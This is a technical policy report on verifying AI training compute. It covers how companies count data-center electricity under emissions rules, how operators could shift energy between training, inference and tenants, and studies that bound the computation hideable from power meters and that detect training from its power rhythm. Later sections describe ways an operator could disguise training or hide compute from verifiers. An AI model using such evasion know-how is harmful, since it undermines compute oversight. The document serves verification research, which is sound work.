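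Reported figures also depend on which emissions a company counts in each scope. When Google rents space in another company's data center, Alphabet counts the electricity for Google's servers in Scope 2. In 2025, it counted the building's overhead, such as cooling, in Scope 3. The overhead emissions are still in Alphabet's overall total, but anyone comparing only Scope 2 figures would miss them.

Accountants who review these reports check whether the numbers follow the stated method. Ernst & Young found nothing in Alphabet's figures that needed material correction, but warned that different acceptable techniques "can result in materially different measurements". Companies also set some of the methods themselves. Microsoft, for example, reports one total under the GHG Protocol's rules and another, about 4% lower, that is partly based on criteria its management chose.

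### Do certificates cut emissions?

Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies with climate goals certified by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). Most of the Scope 2 reductions these companies reported between 2015 and 2019 came from renewable energy certificates, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* reports that the real reduction was closer to 10%. If the trend continued, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts companies had pledged would not be real, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*.

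These estimates assume that the certificates did nothing to increase renewable generation. That is reasonable for a cheap certificate from an old hydroelectric dam, which would have run anyway, but wrong for a contract that led to a new wind farm. A follow-up study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025), found that a few companies had replaced doubtful certificates with valid ones and would look better under stricter rules.

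The main defense of market-based accounting is that it rewards companies for financing clean power. A company cannot choose which power plant's electricity reaches its building. If it signs a ten-year contract with a new solar farm, the developer can borrow against the promised income, but the company's location-based emissions barely change because the farm's effect on the grid average is shared among all customers. Amazon has deals for more than 712 projects with 42 GW of capacity, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. Its location-based figures would barely reflect these deals. Defenders add that the method is meant to record what a company buys, so it doesn't need a physical link to the electricity the company uses.

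This is a good argument for giving companies credit for new projects, but a much weaker one for the current rules, which let a certificate from an old dam cut reported emissions as much as a contract that got a wind farm built.

Market-based figures can also total less than a grid's actual emissions. Suppose a grid generates 1,000 GWh a year, half from wind and half from gas that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Total emissions are 200,000 tonnes. One company uses 500 GWh, buys all the wind certificates and reports zero. If the other customers use the grid average of 0.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they report 100,000 tonnes, and nobody reports the other 100,000.

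To prevent this double counting, the other customers can use a "residual mix", which leaves out power that someone has already claimed. In this example, the residual mix is all gas, so they report the full 200,000 tonnes. But comprehensive residual figures exist only for Europe, and Alphabet acknowledges in its notes that double counting may occur elsewhere.

### The dispute over hourly matching

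The GHG Protocol began revising its Scope 2 guidance in 2022. Its most contested proposal would require large companies to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour instead of over a year.

The data center in the example uses 274 MWh a day, or a steady 11.4 MW. Suppose its owner buys enough solar power to equal the site's annual use, and that power arrives evenly over eight hours each day. Under annual matching, all of the site's electricity counts as clean. Under hourly matching, only the electricity used in those eight hours does, which is a third of the total. The other 67 GWh a year would count as about 21,700 tonnes of emissions at the grid average rate, and probably more at the residual rate.

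A second proposal, deliverability, would require the power to come from a place that could plausibly supply the data center. A company in Virginia can currently claim wind power from Texas, although very little electricity can flow between the two grids.

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports the results of a consultation that closed in January. Respondents rated hourly matching from 1 to 5. In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 mean support, and ratings of 1 and 2 mean opposition.

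| Respondents | Number | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Nonprofits | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All, including others | 909 | 22% | 70% |

Neither result is surprising, because companies would have to pay for the change and software providers could sell the tools for it. Companies made up nearly half of the respondents, but even among the others, support was only about 32%.

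Among supporters, 96% chose the mismatch between generation and use, such as claims to run on solar power at night, as a reason for their support. Among opponents, 87% feared that the proposed rule would discourage companies from buying clean power, and 86% objected to the cost and paperwork. A few pointed out that the rule does not require power to come from new projects. This gap is serious because an old dam that generates at the right hour would still count, and the problem that Bjørn and colleagues identified would remain.

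Companies have tried to influence the rules in other ways. Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric and others signed a letter asking for both requirements to be optional, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol*. John Powers, then a vice president at Schneider Electric, argued that hourly matching would steer money away from large long-term contracts. GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* reports that an Amazon employee group accused the company of pressing standards bodies to weaken their rules.

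Other companies are moving toward hourly matching. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, Google began using hourly certificates in 2025, and it plans to expand their use (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). In June 2026, the nonprofit Climate Group launched a business coalition to promote round-the-clock carbon-free electricity (BusinessGreen, 2026, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*).

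In July, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group of about 45 experts to develop several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how companies can help the climate. The group was due to meet in September to look for a compromise, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. According to GHG Protocol (2026), the rules will become part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization, which will be published at the end of 2028 after another consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Under the plan, companies would report physical emissions, contractual emissions and the effects of their climate projects in separate statements, without subtracting one from another.

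The Science Based Targets initiative has made hourly matching optional for now. But it will require large electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour (Wright 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*).

### Dividing a site's energy between training, inference and tenants

Electricity figures for individual data centers are starting to become public. According to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*, Microsoft published its site-level figures for the first time in 2026, and its data center in Boydton, Virginia, used more than 3 million MWh in a year. That is enough electricity for about 36 training runs on H100s at the American compute threshold.

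An operator that had to separate training from the rest of such a total could make the same kinds of choices as companies do in emissions accounting. Suppose a 100 MW site delivers 730 GWh to its IT equipment in a year. The operator uses 210 GWh for training and 320 GWh for inference, and its tenants use the other 200 GWh.

| How the operator divides the energy | Training | Inference | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
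| By actual use | 210 GWh | 320 GWh | 200 GWh |
| By the share of servers each tenant has rented | 118 GWh | 320 GWh | 292 GWh |
| By the mix in one quiet month | 53 GWh | 477 GWh | 200 GWh |
| By a narrow definition of training | 150 GWh | 380 GWh | 200 GWh |

Every row adds up to 730 GWh, so an accurate meter for the whole site could not show which one was right.

In the second row, tenants have rented 40% of the servers but leave some idle, and the operator runs its own training jobs on those. Dividing the energy by contract assigns the tenants 92 GWh that the operator used for training. Cloud companies often put idle capacity to use, so this could happen without any intent to deceive.

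In the third row, the operator measures training's share of its energy in a month when that share was only 10%, then applies it to the whole year. At 70 GWh of IT energy per 10^26 FLOP, the true training energy corresponds to 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the reported figure to less than 8 × 10^25. If the operator trained only one model, the choice of month would make that model appear to be below the American threshold when it was well above it. The GHG Protocol's draft has a similar weakness, because it would let companies without hourly data estimate their use from standard load profiles.

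In the last row, the operator used 60 GWh to generate text for its models to train on. The operator reports this energy as inference, although the European Commission's guidelines may count much of the computation toward training compute.

Electricity can also be missing from both companies' reports when one leases data center space from the other. The landlord might assign a hall's electricity to the tenant, while the tenant omits that electricity because it does not control the building. Each report could follow its own rules, and a verifier would notice the gap only by comparing both with the site's meter.

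It should be easier to check how much of a data center's energy went into training than to check which emissions the data center caused. Nobody can identify the power plant that supplied a data center, but each training job runs on particular chips at particular times, and the operator's scheduling software normally records which ones. Energy can therefore be attributed to training based on what actually ran, rather than by contract or an annual average. This is harder for a verifier to do because the operator keeps those records.

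## Can total energy use reveal hidden computation?

Total energy use can reveal hidden computation only when the hidden amount is large. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate the most computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter on one Nvidia A100. Their worst case is 1.16 times the chip's maximum computation in its declared number format, and in tests they hid 0.41 times that maximum. Extra checks and assumptions lower the worst case to 0.059 times the maximum, but they depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can currently observe.

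In this study, the operator declares how many operations it ran and in which number format, and the verifier checks whether the chip used more energy than that work could account for. The meter sits outside the chip, so its readings never pass through hardware or software that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work really ran. The second assumption is a strong one, because meter readings cannot confirm it. An operator that skipped its declared work could use the whole chip for other work.

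### Why one reading fits many workloads

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that does not depend on how much the chip computes, such as power lost to current leaking through idle circuits. Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Suppose a meter reads 300 W, of which 80 W is overhead. The other 220 W could power 110 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each, or 220 trillion at 1 pJ each. Measuring for longer does not help, because a month's total energy is also consistent with both.

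A verifier could detect hidden computation from total energy use if energy per operation were nearly constant, but it varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an A100 GPU with 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation.

| What varies | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit to 8-bit) | 13.5 |
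| Data values | 1.88 |
| Where in memory the data sit | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (estimated) |

The voltage figure is an estimate because the computing platform did not allow control of the clock speed, which determines the voltage. Memory location would probably matter more for programs that move a lot of data and do little arithmetic.

A chip's energy use depends partly on the data it processes, because a circuit uses much of its energy when its transistors switch. Multiplying the same numbers over and over switches fewer of them. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect on the A100 chips in an American supercomputer. A chip drew about 239 W when every entry in a matrix was the same. With random entries, it drew 398 W and ran 4% slower, so its energy per operation, including idle power,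 was 74% higher.

On a newer chip, the B300, data values also changed the speed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that one type of matrix multiplication took 39% less time when one of the matrices was all zeros than when its entries were random. One possible explanation is that the random data needed more energy, so the chip reached its power limit and slowed its clock. This is unproven because the researchers did not record power or clock speed. If it is right, a meter could show nearly the same power in both cases even though the chip computed 64% faster with the zeros.

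Energy per operation varies much less across ordinary workloads than between these extremes. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, tested how well a single fixed energy per operation predicts the energy use of common AI calculations on a B200. The average error was 5.9% and the largest was 25%. When they added counts of the data moving through the chip and a model of its voltage, the average error fell to 0.69%. But they chose the programs themselves and used typical data, and an operator hiding computation could use different programs and unusual data. The counts also come from the chip, so a verifier would have to trust the operator's machine.

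### Deriving the bound

Kimpson and colleagues define β (beta) as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, expressed as a fraction of the chip's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the chip could perform over the same period at peak speed in the declared format. Both energy and time limit how much computation an operator could hide.

The energy limit comes from the verifier's uncertainty about honest work. Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only if the reading is too high. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to allow for the declared work and the overhead using as much energy as they plausibly could. If they used less, the difference could have powered something else:

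hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Dividing by capacity turns this into a straight line:

energy limit = s × h + b

Here h is the declared work as a share of capacity. The slope s is the range of energy per declared operation divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation. The intercept b is the range of overhead power divided by the power needed to run the lowest-energy hidden operations at the chip's peak speed in the declared format.

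Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

capacity limit = γ × (1 − h)

The capacity ratio γ (gamma) is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared format. At any value of h, β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time, so β is largest where the limits are equal:

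β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

For the headline figure, the declared work is 16-bit and the verifier can confirm this. Energy per declared operation then ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The hidden work is 8-bit, which an A100 can run twice as fast as 16-bit work, so γ is 2.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per hidden operation by adding increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a fixed amount of declared work in ten-second tests. Each added operation took about 0.53 pJ, and they used a cautious lower estimate of 0.51 pJ. This is below the 0.786 pJ minimum in the earlier tests because the earlier figures are averages that include a share of the overhead energy, which the chip uses whether or not the extra work runs.

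For overhead, they measured the chip in several idle states. It drew 62.9 W when cold and 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing 5% either way for sensor error gives a range of 41.2 W. With the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the calculation is:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 ÷ 159 = 0.26

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

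The limits are equal when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The next table shows this case for one chip over one hour, in megajoules (MJ).

| | No hidden work | Most hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work | 1.04 MJ | 0.52 MJ |
| Overhead | 0.36 MJ | 0.22 MJ |
| Hidden work | 0 | 0.66 MJ |
| Meter reading | 1.40 MJ | 1.40 MJ |

At 0.51 pJ per operation, 0.66 MJ is enough for 1.3 × 10^18 hidden 8-bit operations. This exceeds the chip's 16-bit capacity of 1.12 × 10^18 operations over the hour, but the chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast. The declared work needs at least 42% of the hour, which leaves at most 58% for hidden work. At double speed, that is enough time for 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity, or about 1.3 × 10^18 operations.

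The assumption that 8-bit work runs twice as fast as 16-bit work comes from the chip's published peak speeds, but in the study's own tests it ran only 1.25 times as fast. With the measured speeds, β would be 0.91.

### When the meter helps

How much the meter contributes depends on how much work the operator declares.

| Declared share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
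| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The meter is most useful when an operator says its chips are idle, because it then cuts the possible hidden work from twice the chip's capacity to about a quarter of it. Once the declared work passes 42% of capacity, the meter no longer tightens this bound, because the chip would run out of time before its energy use became suspicious.

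A well-run training job has a utilisation of about 40%, almost exactly the worst case for the verifier. But the capacity limit overstates how much other work the operator could fit in, because it treats the remaining 60% as free time. Much of that time consists of short waits, which would be harder to fill than a free half-hour.

### What the tests demonstrated

The bound of 1.16 uses the value of each uncertain quantity that leaves the most room for hidden work, and a real chip may not be able to reach all of those values at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore compared pairs of ten-second runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did hidden work. The run with hidden work passed if it used no more energy than the other run's average plus a small allowance for normal variation.

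The largest amount of hidden work that went undetected was 41% of capacity, when declared work was 21.6% of capacity. Energy per declared operation differed by 1.02 pJ between the two runs, and the hidden work used 0.54 pJ per operation. These figures alone give 0.216 × 1.02 ÷ 0.54 = 0.41. The formula allows 72% at that declared share. Most of the gap seems to come from the 26 percentage points the formula adds for differences in overhead, which apparently were not used to hide work in the test.

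Time also limited the tests. When declared work exceeded about 24% of capacity, the hidden work no longer fit into the ten seconds, so the tests could not get near the worst case at 42%. The true maximum for this chip is probably between 0.41 and 1.16.

The 0.41 is also less alarming than it seems, because the hidden operations used about as little energy as multiplying by zero. Kimpson and colleagues obtained their 0.51 pJ minimum from matrices filled with zeros, which compute nothing useful. When they ran part of a real language model in 8-bit, the added work took at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the energy hidden in the test would have been enough for only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity.

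### Checks that lower the bound

A verifier with more information can narrow the ranges in the formula. Each row of the next table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies β to 25,000 A100s running for 90 days, which could perform at most 6.1 × 10^25 16-bit operations. This calculation assumes that every chip behaves like the one in the study.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Change in the formula | β | Hidden operations |
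|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit | None | 1.16 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Its energy use, from re-running it at the same clock speed | Declared range: 1.09 → 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the tested language model | Hidden work: 0.51 → 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| The chip was in use throughout | Overhead range: 41.2 → 31.3 W | 0.059 | 3.6 × 10^24 |

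The verifier can repeat the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy, so it doesn't have to guess how much energy the operator's data took to process. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference between chips of 0.05 pJ per operation. They did not test other chip models, firmware or cooling systems. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, β would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

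Re-running the work helps very little unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage can vary by 10% either way, the energy can vary by a factor of about (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or 1.5. A verifier that re-ran the work without knowing the clock speed would have a β of about 1, barely better than 1.16.

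A verifier could learn the clock speed in three ways: the chip could report it in a form the operator can't falsify, the site could lock its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the chip's electromagnetic signal. Kimpson and colleagues judge that no verifier can deploy any of these today, so 0.34 and the lower figures apply to a future verifier.

Re-running also requires the operator's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data center that all parties trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order" for rival states.

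**The method assumes that hidden work is useful.** The 2.53 pJ figure comes from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, processing real text. Kimpson and colleagues tested two configurations and warn that other useful work might take less energy per operation. The verifier cannot check the assumption because it cannot see the hidden work.

Even without any re-running, assuming 2.53 pJ in the original formula lowers β from 1.16 to 0.40. That is nearly as large a reduction as re-running achieves, and it needs no new equipment. The assumption seems reasonable for a rule about training, since an operator would gain nothing by secretly multiplying zeros. But the 2.53 pJ figure comes from measuring two configurations on one chip, and a treaty would need a figure based on many more measurements.

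The original overhead range starts at the value for a cold chip, one that has not yet run anything. A chip that works throughout the measurement cannot be in that state, which narrows the range to 31.3 W. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the final β of 0.059. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly could reduce β to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier that assumes the hidden work is 16-bit. They argue that nobody could train a frontier model in the A100's 8-bit integer format. Assuming 16-bit work lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed. The assumption is reasonable for an A100 but weaker for newer chips, which have 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that developers already use for training.

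Even a hidden fraction of 0.059 is a lot of computation at a large site. For the 25,000 chips in the table, the hidden work would be about a third of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 70,000 A100s, equivalent to about 22,000 H100s, it could reach that threshold in 90 days. A site ten times larger could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the same time. If the same fraction applied to H100s, this would take about 220,000 of them, and the site would draw about 265 MW, slightly less than xAI's Colossus in 2025.

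### From one A100 to a data center

The formula is general, but the numbers come from one chip model. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power measurements from AI workloads, shows that H100s and H200s use less energy per token than A100s. The capacity ratio can also be higher on newer chips. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), a B200 ran four times as fast at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit. If γ rose from 2 to 4 and nothing else changed, β would be 1.56. In practice the energy figures would change too, so a verifier would need new measurements for each chip model.

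Kimpson and colleagues also relied on the chip's own energy counter, although they propose an external meter. Yang, Adámek and Armour (*Part-time Power Measurements*, 2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia chips and found that the built-in power readings could be off by about 5%. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power only 25% of the time. It is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gaps. The A100 study by Kimpson and colleagues mostly used steady, repetitive work, which should limit the error.

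An external meter at the grid connection would not rely on the operator's sensors, but it would also record cooling and power-delivery losses, which would widen the overhead range. If the verifier knows only that the site's PUE is between 1.2 and 1.3, this adds about 31 W of uncertainty for a chip drawing 400 W. That would double the overhead range in the last row of the table and raise the lowest β from 0.059 to about 0.10.

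The 1.16 figure could itself be too low. Kimpson and colleagues describe it as a safe upper limit because it combines the worst values they measured. Combining them is too generous to the operator, but the values themselves may not be extreme enough. During the measurements, the chip set its clock speed automatically and stayed within about 3% of the same value. An operator could choose from a much wider range, so the true range of energy per operation may be larger.

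Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a data center, where thousands of chips share power and cooling equipment, and they leave this case as an open problem. The operator could divide its declared work among the chips in many ways, and different chips could use different number formats. The study also uses only total energy, whereas a companion study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), looks for the timing patterns that training produces.

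## Can the pattern of power draw reveal that a model is being trained?

In simulations, the pattern of power draw reveals most training runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector that found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of a data center's power readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It looks for the iteration cadence, a rhythm of roughly one cycle per second that appears when thousands of chips train a model in step. The main doubts are that other loads can produce a similar rhythm, that equipment installed to protect the grid can smooth it out, and that the detector has been tested only on simulated readings.

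### Why training has a rhythm

To train a large model, developers split each batch of text among thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results over the network so that every copy of the model gets the same update. No chip can start the next batch until the slowest has finished, so all the chips draw high power at the same time while they compute and low power while they communicate.

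A chip's power draw can fall sharply when it switches from computing to communicating. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth these swings, puts the drop at 80% for an H100, so a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a smaller drop of about 30%, with computing taking up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

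Nothing makes chips that answer users' questions pause together. Prompts arrive at random, and each server works through its own queue, adding new requests and dropping finished ones at every step. The chips' power draw still fluctuates, but over a broad range of frequencies. The difference from training grows with the number of chips. If 10,000 chips each swing by 500 W in step, as in training, the site's power swings by 5 MW. If they swing independently, most of the swings cancel and the total fluctuates by only about 50 kW (500 W × √10,000).

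Utilities have recorded the cycles in power draw from AI training on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion Energy showed a load cycling about 0.4 times a second, which engineers first mistook for a stability problem. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) analyzes Dominion's readings of a 100 MW AI training load, whose main cycle was also slower than once a second. At some sites, then, the pattern can still be detected on the grid after the site's power supplies and transformers.

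### Following a line that drifts

A spectrum shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency, and a steady rhythm appears in it as a narrow peak, or line. A simple test would look for the tallest peak in the spectrum of the whole power trace, but the rhythm of a real training run drifts. One slow chip delays all the others, and overheating or network congestion can cut a cluster's speed by tens of percent for anywhere from seconds to hours. These changes spread the peak across neighboring frequencies, so it no longer stands out.

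Kimpson, Baker and Graham borrowed a solution from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. Their detector cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. It divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second into 23 narrow bands and measures how far each band stands out from the rest of its frame:

contrast = ln(strength in the band ÷ median strength in the frame)

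It then picks one band per frame to form the path with the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of bands moved) ÷ number of frames

The penalty for moving lets the path follow a line that drifts slowly, but it greatly lowers the score of a path that jumps between random peaks. Suppose a training line is ten times as strong as the median in every frame, for a contrast of 2.3, and drifts by 12 bands over the five minutes. The path that follows it scores 2.3 − 12/36, or about 2.0. In one simulated trace of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, by keeping only the best route to each band as it moves from frame to frame.

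### What the simulations found

In the simulated data center, one workload accounts for 90% of peak power. It is either a large training run, based on Ko and Zhu's model, or inference. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background have weak rhythms of their own, so the detector has to pick out one strong rhythm among several weak ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, which should make the test harder.

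They generated 200 traces of each kind at every level of drift and set the threshold so that 1% of the traces without a dominant training run triggered an alarm. The detector caught every large run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at the largest drift they tried, 1.5 cycles per second. A simple search for the tallest peak caught 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% at 0.4. A second fixed-frequency test never caught more than 3%.

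A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day. For longer observation, the verifier combines the windows. It calculates p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high as the one observed, and converts it into a measure of evidence:

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier multiplies these values together through the day and raises an alarm once the product exceeds 1,000. A typical window with no hidden run has a p of 0.5 and an e of 0.7, which shrinks the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 reference windows has an e of about 35, and two of those in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, this method raised three false alarms.

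Attempts to disguise a training run usually failed. The researchers tried eight strategies at 46 settings, and at 43 of those settings the detector still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. The strongest strategy they found hid 73% of windows without slowing the chips down. Over a full day, 13% of runs disguised this way escaped detection. Longer monitoring would probably not have caught most of these, because the evidence did not build up over time in 25 of the 26 runs that escaped.

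In small-scale training, that strategy required 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after the operator retuned the training settings. If the 93% increase held at larger scale, matching a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 162 GWh on H100s instead of 84. The extra compute might deter a company with competitors more than a state with chips to spare. However, the 93% figure comes from a model with 30 million parameters, over 10,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the increase at frontier scale could be quite different.

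### The meter it needs

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A reading averaged over a whole cycle mixes the high and low phases. Averaging reduces a swing in power to sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ) of its true size, where f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the averaging time in seconds.

| Averaging time | Share of a once-a-second swing that remains | Detection rate |
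|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 94% |
| 1 second | 0% | 32% |
| 15 minutes | Less than 0.04% | Not tested |

The detection rate at one second is not zero because most of the simulated runs did not cycle exactly once a second.

The requirement of two readings a second is a little optimistic. A meter must normally take at least two readings per cycle to record a rhythm, so the fastest rhythm in the search range would normally require 3.4 readings a second. Two readings a second were enough in the simulation because the meter had no filter to remove faster fluctuations, which appeared in the data as false, slower rhythms that the detector could still find. A meter with a sharp filter would need the higher rate. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

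The 28 MW swing of the 50,000-chip job would shrink to 10 kW at most in the readings of a 15-minute billing meter, and no analysis could recover the rhythm from one reading every 900 cycles. But instruments fast enough to record it are common on the grid. Phasor measurement units, which grid operators use to watch for instability, typically report 30 or 60 times a second, as Cheerla and Yogarathnam note.

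### Equipment that smooths power

Grid operators want to reduce the regular power swings that a verifier would look for, because large swings can damage equipment and set off oscillations elsewhere on the network. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits a large customer's power oscillations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The 28 MW swing in the example would almost certainly break that limit. Developers can reduce the swings by changing the training software, using power-smoothing features on the chips or adding energy storage to the racks, as *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes. Some have a strong commercial reason to do so, because new data centers have been denied over the instability that training can cause, according to *EasyRider*.

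Partial smoothing may not make training much harder to detect. A site could meet Southern Company's limit and still have a swing of several megawatts, which is easy to measure. In the simulations, removing half of the fluctuation around the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more near the middle of the search range lowered the rate to between 45% and 63%.

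Rack equipment like EasyRider's goes further and spreads each change in power over 30 seconds or more. If it acted like a simple filter with a 30-second time constant, it would shrink a once-a-second swing of 28 MW to about 150 kW, or 0.5% of its original size. A precise meter might still detect the remaining swing, because the filter would also weaken most other fluctuations in the load. A large enough battery could flatten the load completely, a case Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not simulate.

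The verifier's best response is to move the meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still has its full rhythm. A meter on the storage would work too, since a battery that evens out the swings has to charge and discharge at the same cadence. Either placement is simple when one large battery serves a building or a row, but storage inside each rack requires a meter in each rack, which is more expensive and more intrusive. A rule that relied on power traces would therefore have to specify where the meters go before operators installed smoothing equipment.

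### Runs outside the detector's range

Power draw in some large training runs swings more slowly than the detector's minimum of 0.3 cycles per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of H100 jobs whose power swings repeated anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Llama 3.1 405B's swings were probably among the slower ones. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of the run, and each batch took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^7), or 3.9 × 10^19 operations. At 40% utilisation, 16,384 H100s need about six seconds for that, which is 0.17 cycles per second.

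Such a run might still trigger an alarm, because an abrupt on-off cycle also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, and *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* reports these harmonics in Dominion's readings. A verifier could also search lower frequencies with longer frames. But the simulated runs all had cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second before drift, so the 96% detection rate is weak evidence that a verifier would detect a run like Meta's.

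Asynchronous training is harder to detect. If groups of chips don't wait for each other at every step, the site's total power draw may have no common rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham exclude such runs from those their detector is meant to catch. They did simulate one irregular run that they call asynchronous, and three alternative classifiers caught between 47% and 100% of its traces. Frontier developers typically train synchronously, so this gap will matter more if that changes.

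### False alarms from other periodic loads

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) pointed out in April 2026 that no published study had measured false positives for power-based training detection. Researchers have since begun to measure them, but for whole facilities only in simulation. The simulated 1% false-positive rate for five-minute windows is rough because it is based on two false alarms in 200 traces. The true rate could plausibly be 3%.

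A bigger problem is that the detector responds to any strong rhythm in its range. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five non-training loads with a cycle similar to that of training, including a non-AI program running in a loop, a power controller switching back and forth and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Three classifiers that used more features of the trace than the original detector each labeled at least 97% of these traces as training. When two loads produce the same power trace, better analysis cannot tell them apart, because the meter records nothing else that could distinguish them.

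Some of these rhythms occur in practice. The power-management system of an A100 produced a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the chip's load varied. This fluctuation should fade at a large site because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized. Compliant inference can also be periodic, for example when a company runs a large evaluation in regular batches. In the Dominion data, the voltage at a data center that was not training AI sagged once a second for hours. If such sags also affected the site's power draw, they would produce a spectral line near the middle of the detector's search range.

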